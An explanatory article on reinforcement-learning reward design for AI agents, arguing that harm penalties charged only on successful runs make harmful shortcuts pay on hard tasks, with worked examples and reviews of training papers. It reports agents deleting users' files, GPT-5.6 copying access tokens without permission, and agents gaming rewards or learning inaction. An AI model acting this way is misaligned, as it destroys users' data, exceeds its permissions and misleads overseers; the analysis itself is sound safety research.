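# Perverse incentives from penalties that apply only when an agent succeeds

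## Rewards, penalties and when they are charged

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. The score normally includes a reward for completing the task, and often deductions for causing damage, breaking rules or using a lot of computing time. A success-only penalty is a deduction that applies only if the agent completes the task. An agent that fails receives no deduction, whatever it did before failing. An unconditional penalty applies to every attempt, successful or not. This small difference in how the score is calculated can lead to quite different behaviour after training.

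### One accident, scored twice

In September 2026 a software developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a program for analysing historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly, but the last required rebuilding a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were actually links to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Roughly 7,300 were due for deletion anyway, but the other 48,218 were live, and the agent had also destroyed the stored versions needed to restore them.

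Nobody scored that run, which was ordinary use of a finished product. Suppose a developer had to score one like it during training. A fix that passes its tests earns 1 point, and every 10,000 working files lost count as one unit of harm, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit. (This is far too low for real files, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The run's loss comes to about 5 units, a penalty of about 0.5. If the fix passes, the run scores 0.5 under either kind of penalty. If the fix fails, the run scores −0.5 under the unconditional penalty but 0 under the success-only penalty, the same as if the agent had failed without touching any files.

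### How a score changes an agent

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities are the model's policy, which is how likely it is to take each possible action in a given situation. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe training as a loop that samples responses to a prompt, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. For a coding agent, a rollout may include many commands and file edits, with a reward only at the end.

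When a computer can check the answer, the main part of the reward is usually a binary success signal. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports, for example, that DeepSeek's models received 1 for a correct answer to a maths or coding problem and 0 otherwise.

An "incentive" here is a property of the training loop, and the agent doesn't need to calculate anything to be affected by it. Willison (2026) reproduced a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common case, the model was running with full access and no protective sandbox. It tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. That account describes a risky way of working, not scheming. A penalty for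 lost files would make this way of working rarer, provided the penalty applies to the runs in which the mistakes happen.

Whether a reward strengthens or weakens a behaviour depends on what the trainer compares it with. The advantage of a rollout is how much better or worse it scored than some baseline: training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a popular way of computing it, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The trainer samples several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the group:

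advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two of the four had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. The lone success counts for more mainly because it is further above its group's mean, by 0.75 against 0.5. Dividing by a smaller standard deviation increases its advantage a little more. The effect of this division grows when nearly all the rollouts in a group succeed or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias among the method's trade-offs.

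Advantages are computed relative to the group, so a penalty affects training only if it differs between rollouts. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a scheme for training cooperating agents that deducts a fixed 0.05 for every speaking turn. Every candidate in a group receives the same deduction, so it cancels out of the advantages and does not discourage speaking. The scheme's 0.10 penalty for an invalid request does affect training, because only some candidates incur it.

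### The two formulas

Let S be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, b the prize for success, H the amount of harm, and λ (lambda) the price per unit of harm. The success-only penalty is

R = S(b − λH)

and the unconditional penalty is

R = bS − λH.

Multiplying out the success-only formula gives bS − λSH, which differs from the other formula only by the extra S in the harm term. When the run succeeds, S is 1 and the formulas agree. When it fails, S is 0, which removes the penalty for harm.

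The table shows the scores of four runs under both, using the numbers from the accident (b = 1, λ = 0.1, and 5 units of harm in the harmful runs). The advantages are calculated by treating the four runs as one GRPO group.

| Run | Success-only reward | Advantage | Unconditional reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.34 |
| Harmful success | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
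| Clean failure | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Harmful failure | 0 | −0.90 | −0.5 | −1.34 |

Under the success-only penalty, the harmless failure and the failure that wiped the disk receive the same reward, so training discourages both equally. The unconditional penalty separates their advantages by almost a full point. It also slightly raises the advantage of the harmful success, whose own reward hasn't changed, because the penalty on the harmful failure lowers the group's average.

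On a hard task, all four rollouts may fail. With a success-only penalty, every reward and advantage is then 0, so the group provides no training signal about harm. An unconditional penalty would give two clean failures advantages of +1 and two harmful failures advantages of −1. This correctly discourages harm, but it also reinforces two runs that failed the task.

Both formulas are used in practice, though seldom in pure form. In *RetroAgent*, Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy. A completed route scores 1.0, minus one penalty for calls to the model that proposes reactions and another for the depth of the route. Each penalty is zero up to 20 units, then 0.02 for every further unit, capped at 0.3. A completed search that made 30 calls therefore loses 0.2 for those calls.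 A failed search scores −1.0 however many calls it made, so the penalty for calls is success-only.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that decides how long a language model should keep reasoning within a budget. The controller's reward penalizes going over budget whether the answer is right or wrong. As the overrun grows, the reward falls from 1 towards 1 − α for a correct answer and from 0 towards −α for a wrong one, where α sets the size of the penalty. Wrong answers that leave the budget underused also lose points, because penalizing only overruns would have given the controller a "perverse incentive" to stop early on questions it had not solved.

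A single reward can combine a penalty that applies only when the agent succeeds with one that applies either way. In *WebSeer* (2025), which trains a search agent, each attempt at submitting an answer multiplies the correctness score by a factor of at most 1. If the factor were 0.9, three attempts would cut a perfect score to about 0.73, but a wrong answer worth 0 would stay at 0 after any number of attempts. Excess length subtracts up to 1 point whether the answer is right or wrong. Each penalty in an agent's training therefore needs to be checked separately to see whether it also applies to failures.

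### Designs that look similar

Several other reward schemes resemble the success-only penalty, and some give identical scores on the four runs above. A fifth run, a success that does 15 units of harm, helps distinguish them.

| Scheme | Clean success | Harmful success | Clean failure | Harmful failure | Success with 15 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
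| Unconditional penalty | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Success-only bonus for clean work | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cancelled reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional penalty with a floor at zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success-only penalty plus a penalty for failing | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The bonus scheme in the table gives 0.5 for finishing, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 that shrinks by 0.1 per unit of harm until it reaches zero. Like the success-only penalty, it does not penalize harm in failed runs. But a finished run always scores at least 0.5, so finishing is always better than failing. Under the success-only penalty, a run that finishes after causing enough harm scores below zero, so the agent would do better by not finishing.

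A bonus for restraint that does not depend on success belongs with the unconditional penalties. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every harmless run differs from subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every harmful run only by a constant, and constants cancel under GRPO. OpenAI used such a bonus to train *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them.

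Under a cancelled reward, a run that breaks a rule earns zero, with no further penalty, so slight and severe violations are treated the same. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a measure that works this way, though it is an evaluation, not a training reward. It credits the model only for completing a difficult task without overwriting data that it should have left alone. The largest version of GPT-5.6 scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and 0.44 for avoiding them while also getting the task right. If these scores are shares of runs, about 39 in 100 runs failed the task without overwriting anything and 17 in 100 overwrote something, and the combined measure gives both groups zero.

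A reward floor is a lower limit on the total reward. With a floor at zero, even an unconditional penalty cannot subtract anything from a failed run that had earned nothing, so the harmful failure again scores 0. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several rounds, limits the total to between −1 and 1, which leaves room for deductions from failed attempts.

*COBALT* also deducts 0.1 when a program passes none of its tests. *RetroAgent* penalizes failure much more heavily, giving −1.0 for any failed search. Such penalties make success more attractive, which may be all the designer wants, but they add no penalty for harm. In the last row of the table, both failures drop to −1 and still score the same.

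### What counts as harm

H can stand for damage, such as the deleted files, for rule-breaking or for resource use. Rule-breaking can leave no damage behind. In one case that OpenAI described, a job could not read its cloud files, and GPT-5.6 searched hidden stores of credentials, copied access tokens to another machine without permission and restarted the job. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes violations of this general kind along the agent's path and rewards the outcome separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026) penalizes resource use in a search agent. Three of the five parts of the agent's reward are penalties, two for waste (the number of tool calls and repeated searches) and one for format (malformed commands).

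Most experiments on penalties measure only resource use. A program can count tool calls exactly, but someone has to judge how bad a deletion was. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents used a severity scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Results about wasted searches apply only partly to lost data. The algebra is the same, but a wasted search uses a little computing time, while a single bad command in a real system can do damage that outweighs the value of the task.

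Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward as written and what its designer wants. An agent can score well while doing something the designer would reject, and better training may widen the gap. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race.

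By this definition, a success-only penalty is misspecified whenever the designer also cares about harm in failed runs. Even specialists often misspecify rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for an agent that had to find water and food in a small grid world. 53% wrote one whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, while the learning algorithm added up the rewards over the whole run.

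## Why designers charge only successful runs

Designers who penalize only successful runs usually know that this ignores harm in failed runs. They accept this because scoring failed runs on anything besides success has caused other problems. Some agents learned to do nothing, and others earned points for good habits while getting fewer answers right.

### Penalties that teach inaction

Suppose the values are the same as in the accident, with a prize of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 per unit of harm. A half-trained agent succeeds on one attempt in five and does about 3 units of harm on every attempt. Under an unconditional penalty, an attempt scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average. Doing nothing scores 0, so training favours doing nothing. Under a success-only penalty, an attempt scores 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 on average, so trying is still better than doing nothing. This holds for any chance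 of success above zero, as long as the penalty on a successful run is smaller than the prize.

If 0.1 is the right penalty for a unit of harm, this agent does more damage than good, and on real files it should do nothing. But a training run is practice, normally in a sandbox where the damage hurts nobody. The same agent might succeed nine times in ten after another thousand training steps, but not if it stops attempting the task first. Incentives to keep trying matter most early in training, when nearly every attempt fails.

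Agents did learn inaction in one early experiment. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which whether a cell lives or dies depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for removing red cells or filling blue squares with living ones. It can also destroy fragile green patterns nearby without affecting its basic reward. To discourage this, Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, except the agent's own cell and its goals, and refunded the λ if the cell later returned to that state. The penalty applied whether or not the agent finished its task.

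The table shows how well agents removed red cells on levels that also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells. The figures are shares of the maximum possible on each level.

| Penalty per changed cell (λ) | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
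| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At λ = 1.5 the agent removed almost nothing, and every episode ran to the time limit. The results in the middle rows are arguably worse. New yellow cells counted as changes from the starting state, so the agents destroyed the yellow patterns to avoid the penalty.

This weakens SafeLife as evidence against unconditional penalties in general. The agents were penalized for changes they hadn't made, which probably explains part of their inaction. On levels without spawners, performance fell less, from 0.76 to 0.53 at λ = 2, and damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.10. In a third task, agents only had to walk past green and yellow patterns to an exit. A penalty of 0.1 cut their completion rate from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

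Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a further sweep of penalties in SafeLife. On the removal task, performance dropped abruptly once λ passed about 0.35. Damage fell only after performance had fallen, so no setting gave both good performance and low damage. On the harder task of filling blue squares, every agent's overall score, which combined task reward, speed and damage, was negative, while an agent that never moved would have scored zero. Both experiments show the problem, but neither tested a success-only penalty as a solution.

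### Points that don't require a right answer

Rewarding good habits has a different weakness, because an agent can learn the habits without solving the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes how this happened to the search agent with the five-part reward. One part used a measure called F1 to score the answer's overlap with the correct one from 0 to 1. Another gave a bonus for grounding, which meant that the words of the answer appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. The rest were the penalties for waste and bad formatting. The reward was the sum of all five parts, so a wrong answer could still earn the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties.

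Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the share of test questions that the agent answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Its training score kept rising over the same period, to about 0.50. By step 1,302 the run had collapsed into overlong output. Verma doubled the length limit, the collapse came back at step 1,416, and he concluded that the shape of the reward was at fault. His repair was to multiply everything except correctness by a gate:

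reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) × (grounding bonus − penalties)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike a strict pass-or-fail gate, a smooth gate gives the agent some credit for good habits when its answer is nearly right.

The gate was meant to fix a bonus that was too easy to earn, but it also makes the three penalties apply only when the answer is correct. An agent that makes thirty repeated searches and then answers wrongly scores 0, the same as one that answers wrongly immediately.

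Exempting wrong answers from the penalties may be necessary, because avoiding a penalty counts as much as earning a bonus under GRPO. An agent can therefore gain by answering from memory, which avoids every penalty on searching. At step 1,000, Verma's agent was making only about one search per question. But Verma's ablations, which removed or changed one feature at a time, don't include a run that gates the bonus and leaves the penalties unconditional. A run with no gate kept training but performed worse, so the gate seems to help, though it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from exempting wrong answers from the penalties. Verma also warns that the gate fails on very hard tasks, because if almost every answer is wrong, it stays shut and the agent learns nothing about its habits.

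*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict gate for another search agent. The reward starts at 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and is multiplied by a factor for tool calls and a factor for tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Each factor compares the run's usage with the lowest usage among successful runs on the same question. A correct search that makes twice as many calls as the best one gets a tool factor of 0.54, and if it also uses twice the tokens, its reward drops to 0.29. A failed search scores 0 however few calls or tokens it uses. Xie and colleagues chose this rule so that the agent would never gain by giving a short wrong answer.

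Two stages of training reduced the number of tool-call rounds used by an existing agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, by between 17% and 58% on four benchmarks, and raised its accuracy on all of them. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the average fell from 20.6 rounds to 10.6, while accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%. The first stage, which trained the agent to imitate efficient successful runs, had slightly increased GAIA rounds, so the reduction there came from the second stage, reinforcement learning. These averages combine successful and failed searches, so we can't tell from them whether the failed searches also took fewer rounds.

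### Keeping every correct answer above every wrong one

Much of the evidence on success-only penalties comes from attempts to shorten the reasoning of language models. Long reasoning is expensive, and a model rewarded only for correctness has no reason to stop early. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used this reward:

reward = C × (1 − α · f(length))

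C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function f applies the sigmoid to the answer's standardized length, which is its length minus the average length of correct answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. Comparing answers only within a prompt stops the penalty from falling mainly on hard problems, which need longer reasoning.

Arora and Zanette keep α below 1. Since f lies between 0 and 1, every correct answer then scores more than 1 − α, and so more than the zero given to a wrong answer. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one that is two standard deviations longer scores 0.82. If α were 1.5, the longer answer would score −0.32, and the model would score higher by getting the problem wrong.

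They also prove that the best possible policy under this reward is perfectly accurate, provided that the model can represent any set of probabilities and every prompt has a correct answer within reach. This is because moving probability from any wrong answer to a correct one always raises the expected reward. A real model is far from that optimum after a short training run, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

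Arora and Zanette trained two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems, using α to set the strength of the length penalty. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on the MATH benchmark shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. On the harder AIME competition problems, α = 0.2 cut the average from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, with a 2% loss in accuracy. The reduction was much larger on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a length penalty, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME. The largest value they tried, 0.4, shortened answers so fast that accuracy fell noticeably more.

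Unlike GRPO, Arora and Zanette's method doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so dividing would give the shortest answer an advantage of (α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73. Because α cancels out, the shortest answer gets the same advantage whether the penalty is small or large. It is also the same advantage that the lone success among three failures got in the earlier example. When Arora and Zanette put the division back, answers shrank rapidly and accuracy fell sharply.

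### Whether penalizing wrong answers causes collapse

Arora and Zanette spared wrong answers from the penalty by choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, make the stronger claim that penalizing wrong answers for length destroys training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 maths problems with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per group and 1,200 steps. Their reward, leaving out a fixed bonus for correct formatting, was

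reward = C + 0.3 · C · (1 − length/L) − β · (1 − C) · (1 − length/L)

where L is the limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. The middle term gives correct answers a bonus for brevity. The last term applies only to wrong answers, and β sets its size. Lee and colleagues ran β = 0 twice from different random starting points, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 once each. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the 500-problem MATH-500 test and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

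| Run | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 87.6% / 2,912 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

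All three runs with β above 0 collapsed, meaning that length and accuracy both fell and stayed low. One of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed.

Lee and colleagues propose a two-part mechanism. In groups that mix right and wrong answers, the penalty gives shorter wrong answers a slightly better advantage than longer ones, and over many steps this difference trains the model to cut its reasoning short. In groups where all 16 answers are wrong, only length separates the rewards, so GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation, which they say makes the advantages explode. If the model solves a problem one time in five, about 2.8% of its groups are entirely wrong. They attribute the collapse at β = 0 to a separate process, in which correct answers become too compressed.

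The first difficulty is that the formula above penalizes wrong answers most when they are short. With β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens loses only 0.015, so the term encourages longer wrong answers. The list of formulas in the appendix has the same sign, but the analysis in the main text and the proof in the appendix both assume that shorter wrong answers score higher. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the proposed mechanism pushes in the wrong direction to explain these collapses. If the code used the opposite sign, the printed formulas are wrong.

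The timing of the collapses slightly supports the printed version. A term that lengthens wrong answers should delay the shrinkage, and a larger β should delay it more. Of the three runs, answers shrank most slowly with β = 0.10 and were shortest at step 600 with β = 0.01. Lee and colleagues expect larger values to speed up the collapse, and they attribute the observed order to fluctuations early in training. They could be right, since there was only one run per value.

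The advantages don't grow without bound either. For two wrong answers of different lengths, GRPO's formula gives +1 and −1 however close the lengths are, because the numerator shrinks along with the standard deviation. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. Arora and Zanette's point that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty still holds. In an all-wrong group, β = 0.01 gives the same advantages as β = 0.10.

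The same point suggests another explanation for the collapses. All five runs used the same brevity bonus for correct answers, and when every answer in a group is correct, the division turns that bonus into full-strength pressure to be brief. Such groups are common for a model this good at its task. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in about 18% of groups. This would explain why a run with β = 0 could collapse, and why its token counts followed those of the β = 0.01 run so closely up to step 800. The difference between the two β = 0 runs would then be due to chance. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of β, all three runs with a positive β would collapse one time in eight.

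Lee and colleagues' wider comparison is inconclusive. They report that 8 of 8 runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, against 1 of 6 others, but that totals 14 runs, and the study lists 11 configurations. GRPO-LEAD, one of the methods that collapsed, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 and applies its length term only to correct ones. Another collapsed run used a plain penalty on the length of all answers, which clearly favors shorter ones, and ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens. Since it penalized correct answers as well as wrong ones, either explanation could account for the collapse.

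Lee and colleagues recommend ACOER, which rewards brevity only in correct answers. It compares each answer with a budget that follows the recent average length, and it reduces the brevity bonus when accuracy drops. It finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, a 62% saving. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This is a good result, but a single stable run is weak evidence, because the simpler β = 0 reward was also stable in one of two runs.

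### Waiting until the agent can do the task

*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether wrong answers should be exempt from the penalty. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a length reward borrowed from the Kimi k1.5 model. That reward favours short correct answers and penalizes wrong answers that are longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest in the group. When the team applied it from the start of training, answers collapsed to very short outputs and accuracy became unstable. Restricting it to correct answers prevented the worst of the collapse. The restricted version also measured length against correct answers alone, so two things changed at once, but the direction of the penalty on wrong answers is clear here.

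But restricting the length penalty to correct answers wasn't enough to protect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also tried Arora and Zanette's reward, with its coefficient tuned for each setting. In a maths setup called DeepScaleR, average accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 47.2% under ordinary training. On the logic puzzles, it was 68%, compared with 79%. The model lost ability as its answers got shorter, even though every correct answer still earned a higher reward than every wrong one.

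Yuan and colleagues' own method, Short-RL, adds two more conditions. It penalizes a correct answer only if it exceeds the shortest correct answer by more than a set margin (200 tokens for the logic puzzles). The penalty also applies only while the current batch's accuracy is within a set distance of the best so far (5 percentage points for the same puzzles). Early in training, the penalty was often off. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 79% to 93%, and the average answer during training shrank from 1,477 tokens to 889. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was about the same as under ordinary training, at 48.0%, with answers a third shorter. When they loosened the accuracy condition so that the penalty was nearly always on, answers became shorter still and accuracy could suffer.

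A similar idea is now in use on very large models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters, on coding and other agent tasks. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts apiece, and a rollout averaged more than 100,000 tokens. The length penalty applies only to successful rollouts, and only when the share of successes in the group exceeds a threshold A. In those groups, the deduction is

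X · [clip((ℓ/ℓ\* − 1 − δ) ÷ (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

where ℓ is the length of the rollout and ℓ\* is a reference length taken from a chosen percentile of the group's successes. The tolerance δ is how far a rollout may exceed the reference for free, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum X, and γ controls how steeply it climbs. "Clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

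Suppose A is 0.5, X is 0.3, δ is 0.2, s is 1.2 and γ is 1, with a reference length of 100,000 tokens. A successful rollout that took 170,000 tokens is 70% over the reference. If 12 of the 16 rollouts succeed, it loses 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ 1.0 = 0.15 and scores 0.85, while a failed rollout that took 300,000 tokens loses nothing. If only 6 succeed, no rollout is penalized, however long it was.

Xiaomi says it set the threshold to leave room for exploration on difficult prompts. It also says the penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in length, but it gives no figures for the penalty's effect alone. Total token use still generally rose as performance improved. The same training treats other faults differently. When a tool call is malformed, it withholds reinforcement from the faulty tokens in above-average runs and discourages them more strongly in below-average ones. A developer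 can therefore exempt failed runs from one penalty and still correct other faults in them, at least when a program can identify the exact faulty tokens.

Exploration is a good reason not to penalize long failures, since a long attempt may contain most of a solution that a later attempt completes. It's a much weaker reason to ignore damage, because deleting a user's files rarely brings an agent closer to fixing the program. If a developer replaced length with file loss in Xiaomi's formula, the formula would not penalize the deletion in any failed run, or even in a successful run on the hardest prompts.

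## How the price of harm falls with the chance of success

An agent has to choose its methods before it knows whether the run will succeed. Under a success-only penalty, it is penalized for a harmful method only if the run then succeeds, so the lower its chance of success, the smaller the penalty on average. Even if the stated penalty is the same on every task, it is effectively smaller on the tasks the agent usually fails.

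### Deriving the effective price

Let p be the probability that a run succeeds, and let E[H given success] be the average harm in successful runs. A successful run scores b − λH and a failed run scores 0, so the average over all runs is

expected reward = p(b − λ·E[H given success]) + (1 − p) · 0 = p(b − λ·E[H given success])

Suppose the agent adopts a method that does one more unit of harm in every run without changing its chance of success, p. E[H given success] rises by 1, so expected reward falls by λp, which is the effective price of harm. If λ is 1, an extra unit of harm lowers expected reward by 0.8 points on a task the agent completes 80% of the time, and by 0.1 points on a task it completes 10% of the time.

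Under an unconditional penalty, expected reward is pb − λE[H], where E[H] is the average harm over all runs. Each additional unit of average harm lowers expected reward by λ, whatever p is. Strict liability works similarly in the model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), where an injurer pays whenever an accident happens.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula close to the first one above. It analyses a reward that gives a correct answer 1 minus γ times its length, and a wrong answer 0. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the group's mean reward is n/G times (1 − γ × the average length of the correct answers), which is the first formula with the observed success rate n/G in place of p. The paper uses this expression to study GRPO's baseline. The step to an effective price and the worked example that follows are plain arithmetic,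 not published results.

### A shortcut that pays only on hard tasks

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 1 point for each unit of harm. Its usual method does no harm. A shortcut, such as overwriting a settings file that other programs rely on, raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points but does 2 units of harm, whether or not the run succeeds. A success with the shortcut therefore earns 8 points.

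When p is 0.80, the usual method earns 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 on average and the shortcut earns 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, so the agent does better with the usual method. When p is 0.10, the usual method earns 1.0 and the shortcut earns 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, so the agent does better with the shortcut.

| Chance of success without the shortcut | Usual method, either penalty | Shortcut, success-only penalty | Shortcut, unconditional penalty |
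|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.56 | −1.3 |

The extra 5 percentage points are always worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Under the success-only penalty, the expected charge for the harm is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 at the top of the table but only 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 when p is 0.10. The two methods break even when

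10p = 8(p + 0.05), so 2p = 0.4 and p = 0.20.

If the penalty is unconditional, its expected value is 2 points at every p, so the shortcut loses a net 1.5 points and the agent should always refuse it.

More generally, under a success-only penalty, a shortcut that adds g to the chance of success and does h units of harm raises the agent's expected reward whenever p is below g(b/(λh) − 1). Doubling λ in the example lowers this switching point from 0.20 to 0.075. The developer would need to raise λ to 5 to remove it entirely, and a successful run that used the shortcut would then earn nothing. Dividing the penalty by p would also cancel the discount, but that has its own drawbacks.

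A developer could easily miss this pattern by testing the agent only on tasks it usually completes. They would see no shortcuts and could reasonably conclude that the penalty worked.

### The same discount in length penalties

None of the experiments on length penalties tests the shortcut directly, but several deliberately make the penalty for extra reasoning depend on the success rate. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes every answer, right or wrong, by an amount per token proportional to the model's success rate p on that problem. The average penalty is therefore proportional to p times the average length. A success-only length penalty gives the same average penalty if right and wrong answers are equally long.

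Xiang and colleagues criticize correct-only penalties for treating all problems alike. The stated penalty does, but the expected penalty is smaller on problems the model is less likely to solve. Their own measurements are consistent with this. They divided each model's average token use on its hardest 30% of problems by its average on the easiest 30%. Their method had the highest ratio, 5.35, and the correct-only penalty of Arora and Zanette came second with 4.57. DeepScaleR, their starting model, had a ratio of 2.41. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Arora and Zanette started from a different model and used different training data. Hard problems also need more reasoning under any reward.

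Under Peng and colleagues' method, the penalty falls even faster as the chance of success, p, falls. The method penalizes length only in correct answers and multiplies the penalty by the group's success rate, so the average penalty for a given length is roughly proportional to p². It is 0.64 of the full penalty when p is 0.80, and 0.01 when p is 0.10. In smaller-scale tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut tokens by 37% on grade-school maths and 14% on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with the same kind of training without a length penalty. Accuracy was almost unchanged on the grade-school maths and rose from 25.0% to 26.5% on the AIME.

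*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty on correct answers in the same way but applies the full penalty to wrong ones. If overlong answers are equally common among right and wrong answers, the average penalty is p² + (1 − p) times the full penalty. This multiplier is 0.84 when p is 0.80 and 0.91 when p is 0.10, and it never falls below 0.75. Fully penalizing wrong answers is enough to remove nearly all of the reduction in the average penalty.

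A smaller penalty on hard problems makes sense for long reasoning but not for damage, because a deleted file is worth the same to its owner whether the task was easy or hard.

### Harm that falls in failed runs

The price λp applies when a method does equal harm in successful and failed runs, but many methods don't. More generally, the effective price under a success-only penalty is λ multiplied by the share of expected harm that occurs in successful runs. For example, changing the structure of a database without a backup may do no damage if the change works but destroy all the data if it stops halfway. In that case, the share is zero, and so is the effective price.

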